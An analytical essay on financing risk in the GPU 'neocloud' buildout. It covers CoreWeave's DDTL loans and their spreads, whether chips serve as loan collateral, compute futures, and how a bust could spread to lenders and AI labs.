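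But a take-or-pay contract moves much of this risk to the customer. Once the chips are running, the customer must pay the neocloud even for capacity it doesn't use, whereas a carrier in 2001 usually had no customer obliged to pay for its unused cable. A neocloud's lenders may well have a wider margin for error than the fiber lenders did if the contract is long and the customer stays solvent.

Short-lived equipment also limits how long a glut can last. If companies stopped buying GPUs, the surplus would shrink within several years as the old ones stopped covering their costs. The fiber surplus of 2001 lasted much longer. Rapid technical progress is not new either. In the late 1990s engineers found ways to send many more signals down a single strand of fiber, which is one reason so few of the existing strands were needed.

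Friedman's phrase "any prior infrastructure buildout" is therefore too strong. His claim holds for companies that buy chips without long contracts and need customers to arrive on schedule, but not for AI lending in general. Railway and fiber investors who ran out of money gained little from their assets' long lives, which mostly benefited the next buyers.

### What a bust would leave behind

Some writers think those second owners are reason enough to tolerate a bubble. The economist Carlota Perez argued in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) that crashes followed the arrival of railways, electricity and the car, and that the speculation was necessary because it paid for equipment that cautious investors would not have funded. Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles* applies her argument to AI and predicts both a crash and lasting benefits. In the podcast *Yes, AI Is a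 Bubble. There Is No Question*, Derek Thompson describes a similar sequence in which companies overbuild, a crash follows, and a golden age comes after it.

The obvious reply is that chips age too fast. Friedman's e-waste argument is one version of this, and Kedrosky makes the same point in a passage that Willison quotes: "These are not railroads". Most of what CoreWeave had bought by late 2025 was short-lived, since technology equipment made up about 70 percent of its property and equipment. The share is probably lower for companies that own more of their buildings.

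A reader commenting on Dwarkesh Patel's site argued, however, that if AI collapsed, Nvidia would release new chips more slowly and existing GPUs would stay useful for longer. This is a good objection, because Friedman assumes that anyone who buys old chips will face rivals with much newer ones, and after a crash fewer rivals could afford them. A buyer who had paid almost nothing for H100s would only need to cover their running costs, and surviving AI labs might want the cheap capacity. Even so, this would add only a few years to the chips' useful lives, whereas fiber lasted for decades.

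Buildings and power connections are more like fiber. Hardware is now sitting in warehouses, which suggests that electricity is harder to get than chips in some places. A site with a working power connection could therefore be valuable even if all the equipment inside were out of date. Google already gets an option on power and space when it guarantees FluidStack's rent. A new owner might still have to spend heavily on cooling and wiring because, as Friedman rightly says, newer chips need a different setup.

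The lenders might recover little of that value. If a neocloud that leased its building failed along with its customer, the lenders could claim the aging GPUs, but the landlord would keep the building and the power connection.

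## Warning signs, how a bust could spread and what it would mean for AI labs

Friedman's main warning in 2026 has been that customers renting GPUs might not pay. If they don't, lenders are left with whatever the hardware can still earn, which he called "a recovery floor" in his May post on CoreWeave.

### What two CoreWeave loans show

Friedman's evidence that lenders look mainly at the customer's credit is a pair of CoreWeave loans. The first, DDTL 4.0, closed on March 31 and provides $8.5 billion to serve one investment-grade customer. Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm that worked on the deal, calls it the first GPU-backed financing with an investment-grade rating. Moody's rated it A3 and DBRS rated it A (low), and its floating-rate portion costs 2.25 points above SOFR. The second, DDTL 5.0, closed on May 18 and provides $3.1 billion to serve two large customers below investment grade.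 Moody's rated it Ba2 and Fitch rated it BB+, and it costs 4.50 points above SOFR.

The two loans had the same borrower, kind of hardware and two lead banks. Friedman counts four rating steps between them, which is right if one compares DBRS with Fitch, though Moody's ratings are five steps apart. DDTL 5.0 was the more expensive loan even though CoreWeave guarantees it and gave no such general guarantee for DDTL 4.0. Friedman concludes that the customers' credit explains most of the 2.25-point gap.

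He admits that other things contribute. CoreWeave sold DDTL 5.0 to a wider group of investors who can trade it, and they may want a different return than the banks and insurers that buy investment-grade loans do. He doesn't mention that, because similar chips back both loans, the comparison shows that the customer matters but can't show how much the chips matter.

Rough arithmetic suggests that expected losses explain only part of the gap. A lender's expected annual loss is the chance of default that year multiplied by the share of the loan it would lose. Companies rated around BB+ or Ba2 have historically defaulted at a rate of about 1 percent a year or less. Even if lenders lost everything in each default, that would justify only about one extra percentage point of interest. The rest probably compensates lenders for uncertainty about unfamiliar customers and a new kind of loan.

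Friedman named four developments that would count against his reading:

- A loan backed by a weaker customer prices well below 3.50 points.
- A pool of mid-sized customers earns an investment-grade rating without one strong customer.
- Insurance or some other financial structure lifts a weak customer's loan to investment grade.
- A default occurs and the GPUs protect the lenders well.

The Nvidia rent guarantee described earlier comes close to the third. But lenders then rely on Nvidia's promise to pay, so the guarantee mainly changes whose credit matters rather than proving Friedman wrong.

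### Stress in the newer debt

Lenders took a further risk with DDTL 5.5. CoreWeave's lawyers at Kirkland & Ellis explain in *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026) that the customer contracts behind earlier loans lasted until the debt matured. DDTL 5.5 runs for about five years, but its contracts average about three. Bloomberg named Anthropic and two trading firms, Jane Street and Hudson River Trading, among the customers, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026).

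The banks first offered DDTL 5.5 at 4.25 to 4.5 points above SOFR and a price of 99 cents on the dollar. The spread ended at 5.5 points, and the price was reportedly as low as 97 cents. DDTL 5.0 has the same ratings, but strong demand had let CoreWeave cut its spread by half a point. Friedman published "The Market is Pricing Payment Certainty, Not GPUs" on August 10, as DDTL 5.5 was closing, so this loan is probably part of the stress mentioned in his subtitle.

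The headline fits the shorter contracts, but those contracts also make the chips more important to the lenders. DDTL 5.5 finances 70 percent of the GPUs' cost, according to *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). For the hypothetical $400 million purchase in the first section, that would be a $280 million loan. If the neocloud repaid it in equal payments over five years at 9.5 percent interest, it would still owe about $127 million when a three-year contract ended. To keep up the payments, it would then have to rent out the chips for at least $1.63 an hour, 18 percent below the original $2. H100 rents fell by much more than 18 percent between 2023 and 2025. Repayment therefore depends on future rents as well as on today's customers.

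CoreWeave's unsecured bonds, which have no claim on particular contracts or chips, did worse. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that on October 13 the notes due in 2031 yielded 9.68 percentage points more than US Treasuries. Investors usually call a bond distressed when that gap reaches 10 points. Nvidia owns CoreWeave shares, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that week that CoreWeave's cost of capital was falling.

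CoreWeave's next planned loan suggests that customer credit alone doesn't determine what it pays to borrow. *CoreWeave* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes an investment-grade facility yielding 7 to 7.5 percent, which Bloomberg reported would be backed by a Meta contract. Meta is also the reported customer behind DDTL 4.0, whose fixed-rate portion cost about 5.9 percent in March. Higher benchmark rates may explain part of the increase. If they don't explain all of it, lenders are charging more for a loan backed by the same customer.

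| Date in 2026 | CoreWeave debt | Customers behind it | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | DDTL 4.0, $8.5 billion | One investment-grade customer, reportedly Meta | SOFR plus 2.25 points | Friedman |
| May | DDTL 5.0, $3.1 billion | Two below investment grade | SOFR plus 4.50 points | Friedman |
| August | DDTL 5.5, $2.6 billion | Several, on contracts of about three years | SOFR plus 5.50 points | The Energy Mag |
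| October | Unsecured notes due 2031, already trading | None pledged | Treasuries plus 9.68 points | Cape Fear Advisors |
| November | Planned loan of about $4.5 billion | Reportedly Meta | 7 to 7.5 percent yield | Cape Fear Advisors |

A customer with strong credit also reduces how much shareholders have to contribute. CoreWeave expects the planned loan to cover more than 90 percent of the related capital spending. On a $400 million purchase, shareholders would put in less than $40 million, compared with $120 million if the loan covered 70 percent, as DDTL 5.5 does. A neocloud whose customers have weak credit therefore needs about three times as much new equity for each generation of chips.

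### Bankable revenue, efficient models and future prices

CoreWeave had a backlog of $99.4 billion in signed contracts in the first quarter of 2026. On September 7, Friedman argued in the subtitle of "What Makes GPU Revenue Bankable" that the quality of such revenue matters more than the amount. That quality depends in part on the customer's credit and the wording of the contract. Cape Fear Advisors point out that customers have to pay CoreWeave only if it delivers the capacity. A sound contract can therefore produce no income if the data center is late. Prepayments also make a backlog harder to interpret, because they bring in cash early and leave less to collect when loan payments fall due.

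A day earlier, Friedman had written about Astra, an OpenAI model, and asked what happens to demand for GPU-hours when leading models become more efficient. If a model needs half as many GPU-hours per task, customers have to run twice as many tasks to keep demand level. A member post on CFA UK's forum for investment professionals gives an optimistic example in which the price of AI output halves and use grows fivefold, so spending rises to 2.5 times its old level. The post describes the danger as cheaper AI "without sufficiently higher usage". *Jevons or DWDM?*, by Divergent Compute, proposes checking each quarter whether AI revenue grows faster than the computing capacity that a dollar buys. The rise in GPU rents during 2026 suggests that use has so far grown faster than efficiency.

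A lender can't tell from today's rents what a chip will earn in year four. Oil has a forward curve, the prices at which people will agree now to trade oil for delivery in later months and years, but computing has no widely accepted equivalent. Most large buyers negotiate privately, and Friedman wrote in July that buyers and sellers therefore hold different views of future prices. If computing had a forward curve, a sharp drop two years out would be an early warning of overbuild.

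Futures would also let GPU owners protect themselves against falling rental prices. Suppose the invented neocloud expects to rent out its 10,000 GPUs at market prices next year and sells futures at $2 per GPU-hour. If the market price falls to $1.50, it collects 50 cents per GPU-hour on the futures, or about $44 million over the year. The buyer of the futures, perhaps an AI lab that wanted protection against higher prices, bears that loss. A neocloud with a reliable five-year contract has little need for this hedge. It would be most useful in the last two years of a loan like DDTL 5.5, but only if someone is willing to trade futures that far ahead.

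In *The Compute Market Is Building in the Wrong Order*, Friedman argues that a GPU-hour is a poor unit for trading because an hour on an H100 and an hour on a B200 are different products with no agreed conversion rate. Someone who buys a long contract on H100 time may find that most trading has moved to a newer chip before the contract ends. He wants the US standards agency NIST to define a unit of computing capacity that would outlast any one chip, but he expects exchanges to launch contracts first and suffer for it. A reader replied that electricity became tradable once grid operators could deliver power from many kinds of plant as one product, and that software routing AI work across different chips could make computing tradable in the same way.

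CoreWeave's co-founder Brannin McBee doubts that computing can trade as a commodity yet, because the same chip performs differently in different clouds. Friedman replied in June 2026, in *Can Compute Commoditize if it's Not Fungible?*, that natural gas and electricity also differ from place to place, and that traders use a reference price and price the differences separately. He concedes McBee's more serious point, that gas has pipelines and storage to pull local prices together while computing has nothing comparable. A neocloud that used futures to protect itself against falling rents could therefore gain less on the futures than it lost in rent.

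Exchanges are going ahead anyway. In January Architect Financial announced futures based on price indices from the data company Ornn. Wong and Graham (2026) reported in *The GPU compute index race begins* that major exchanges were working with several index providers by September. Their follow-up, *GPU compute derivatives are put to the test* (2026), cited past trouble with interest-rate benchmarks and onion futures. Banks rigged the Libor interest rate for years, and Congress banned onion futures in 1958 after two traders cornered the market. A thinly traded GPU index could invite similar abuse.

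### How an unwinding could proceed

Friedman describes several steps in a possible chain of failures but doesn't put them into one sequence. In March he started with a neocloud that can't raise money for its next chips, and in May with a customer that can't pay.

CoreWeave has already lost one source of money, unsecured debt. On November 10 its executives said the company would not issue any at current yields and did not plan to issue any through 2027. It intends to rely on loans tied to particular deals, supplier credit, its own cash flow and customers' prepayments, including about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over three months. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals*, read seven of its loan agreements and found that each deal's cash pays that deal's lenders first. The parent company has to cover bond interest, supplier credit and the equity portion of each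 purchase. If the prepayments stopped, the parent could run out of money while every SPV was still paying its lenders on time, which is the corporate failure Friedman expects.

He says the failure would then test the SPV lenders' protection but doesn't explain how. The delivery condition may be the mechanism, although this is an inference. If a bankrupt operator couldn't keep its clusters running, customers could stop paying, and the SPVs would lose money. Lenders would therefore have a strong reason to pay someone to keep the machines on. Damien Klassen, in MacroBusiness' *CoreWeave* (2026), expects the data centers to keep operating and thinks CoreWeave could probably fail with little wider damage.

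But if the customer itself has failed, lenders would have to find a new tenant or sell the chips. In the original invented deal, loan payments are $78 million a year. If the chips rent for $1.50 an hour instead of $2, they bring in about $61 million a year after running costs, or 79 percent of what the lenders are owed. At $1 they bring in $18 million, or 23 percent. Income falls faster than rent because power and staff cost the same as before. Lenders would recover more if the chips kept earning after the fifth year.

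A weakness in the idea of a recovery floor is that AI customers are most likely to default when demand for AI is weak, and rents would probably be low then too. In early 2026 Friedman quoted an analyst's warning that second-hand chip markets would collapse and hyperscalers would have to write down their chips if demand for inference didn't grow sixteenfold. He did not endorse the sixteenfold figure or say how far rents would fall.

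From here, the spread to other borrowers is again mostly inference. GPUs returning to the market would push down rents, so neoclouds whose contracts are ending would have to renew for less. A lawyer quoted by Haynes Boone calls neoclouds "WeWork 2.0", after the failed office-rental company, because some sign 15-year leases on data centers while their customers commit for three years at most. The lawyer also fears that hyperscalers will stop renting from neoclouds once their own data centers are ready, which could start the sequence even if AI use doesn't fall.

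In the last steps, which come from Friedman, lenders call on many guarantees at once, and Nvidia loses both chip sales and the value of its stakes in neoclouds. For now, the shortage of GPUs would probably stop the sequence early, since new customers would quickly rent a failed neocloud's chips at late-November rents.

### A squeeze on shareholders or a credit crisis

The milder outcome is already partly visible. *What Is the Point of the Neoclouds?* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that in one quarter CoreWeave took in $2.58 billion and lost $49 million on its operations before paying $640 million in interest. Its shares closed on August 10 about 52 percent below their record close. A company can go on like this for years, issuing new shares and paying its lenders while the original owners' stakes lose value. Some investors would call that a burst bubble even if no lender lost money.

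A credit crisis would require losses to reach institutions that thought they were safe. GPU loans are only weakly comparable to subprime mortgages, although Fintech Brain Food compares Nvidia to Fannie Mae, which guaranteed a large share of US mortgages before 2008. About $1.3 trillion of subprime mortgages were outstanding in 2007, while CoreWeave has arranged about $27 billion in six GPU-backed loans since 2023. Many subprime borrowers needed to refinance before their payments jumped, whereas the balance on most GPU loans falls every month. Banks had also repackaged mortgages into layers of new securities and funded their holdings with very short-term borrowing, so they had to sell as soon as prices fell. There is little sign yet of GPU loans being packaged and funded this way.

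The resemblance is closer in how different investments depend on the same thing. A researcher writing for Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, points out that technology shares, private loans and data center property may all depend on future demand for AI, so an insurer that owns all three might be less diversified than it thinks. Trouble could also start with property. The investor Alex Davis warned that data center landlords could struggle to refinance and put stress on private lenders even while AI demand was rising, according to Fortune (2025).

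The Bank of England has also warned, without predicting a crisis, that AI companies' growing links with credit markets could raise risks to financial stability if share prices fell sharply.

### What a bust would mean for the labs

Friedman treats AI labs mainly as customers whose credit is hard to judge. In May he called the unrated lab "a genuinely new credit category", with enormous contracts and venture backing but a short financial history. He expected the gap between the two kinds of loan to narrow as labs earned more and moved closer to going public. The gap widened with DDTL 5.5, though that loan's shorter contracts make the comparison imperfect. He does not predict in these posts whether OpenAI or Anthropic would survive a bust or whether AI progress would slow.

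The labs have promised to spend far more on computing than they do now. Ed Zitron, a persistent critic of the industry, puts the commitments of OpenAI and Anthropic at more than $1.1 trillion over the next three to five years. That is $220 billion to $370 billion a year, two to four times the roughly $100 billion he expects them to spend on computing in 2026.

Fast growth makes timing errors dangerous. If a lab signs contracts expecting its revenue to triple every year, a one-year delay leaves it with a third of the expected income when the bills arrive. *The AI Bubble*, by No One's Happy, quotes February remarks in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledged that a revenue forecast off by a year could bankrupt the company.

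Such a failure would affect much stronger companies. Zitron's *Don't Look Up* cites estimates by analysts at Wells Fargo, Barclays and UBS that OpenAI and Anthropic supply 70 percent or more of the AI revenue of Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Zitron argues in *The OpenAI Bubble* that OpenAI's collapse would be the "Lehman Brothers of the AI bubble". The analogy overstates the danger to lenders, because Microsoft, Google and Amazon have large profits from other businesses and would still owe rent to neoclouds. But they would have much less reason to sign the new contracts that neoclouds need to keep borrowing.

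A lab that needed computing power after a crash could benefit from lower rents, because chip owners with no better offer would accept anything above their running costs, which are far below current rents. The labs with the largest commitments would benefit least. A lab committed to renting chips at $2 an hour for five years would keep paying that while a new rival rented the same chips for $1, unless it could renegotiate. It might well be able to, since a supplier would often rather accept a lower rent than lose its biggest customer.

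People who expect progress to stall point out that labs depend on investors' money and that each larger training run needs another expensive cluster. But Dwarkesh Patel argued in July 2026 that computing should become more valuable as AI improves, because more capable models earn more from the same chip. He calculates that an H100 able to do a human software engineer's work should rent for over $250,000 a year, 15 times the market price at the time, although the price of such work would fall as more chips did it. If that is even partly right, AI companies could still have plenty of customers and investors willing to fund them after a wave of neocloud bankruptcies.

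The effect on AI labs would depend heavily on what caused the bust. If neoclouds failed because they had borrowed too much or because hyperscalers had finished their own data centers, the labs would get cheaper computing and could keep growing. If neoclouds failed because the labs couldn't pay them, the labs' research budgets would be among the first things to shrink. In either case, existing GPUs would keep running for several years, so labs could still serve customers and run experiments. The largest new training clusters would be harder to finance, because lenders who had just lost money would ask for stronger guarantees and more cash from shareholders.
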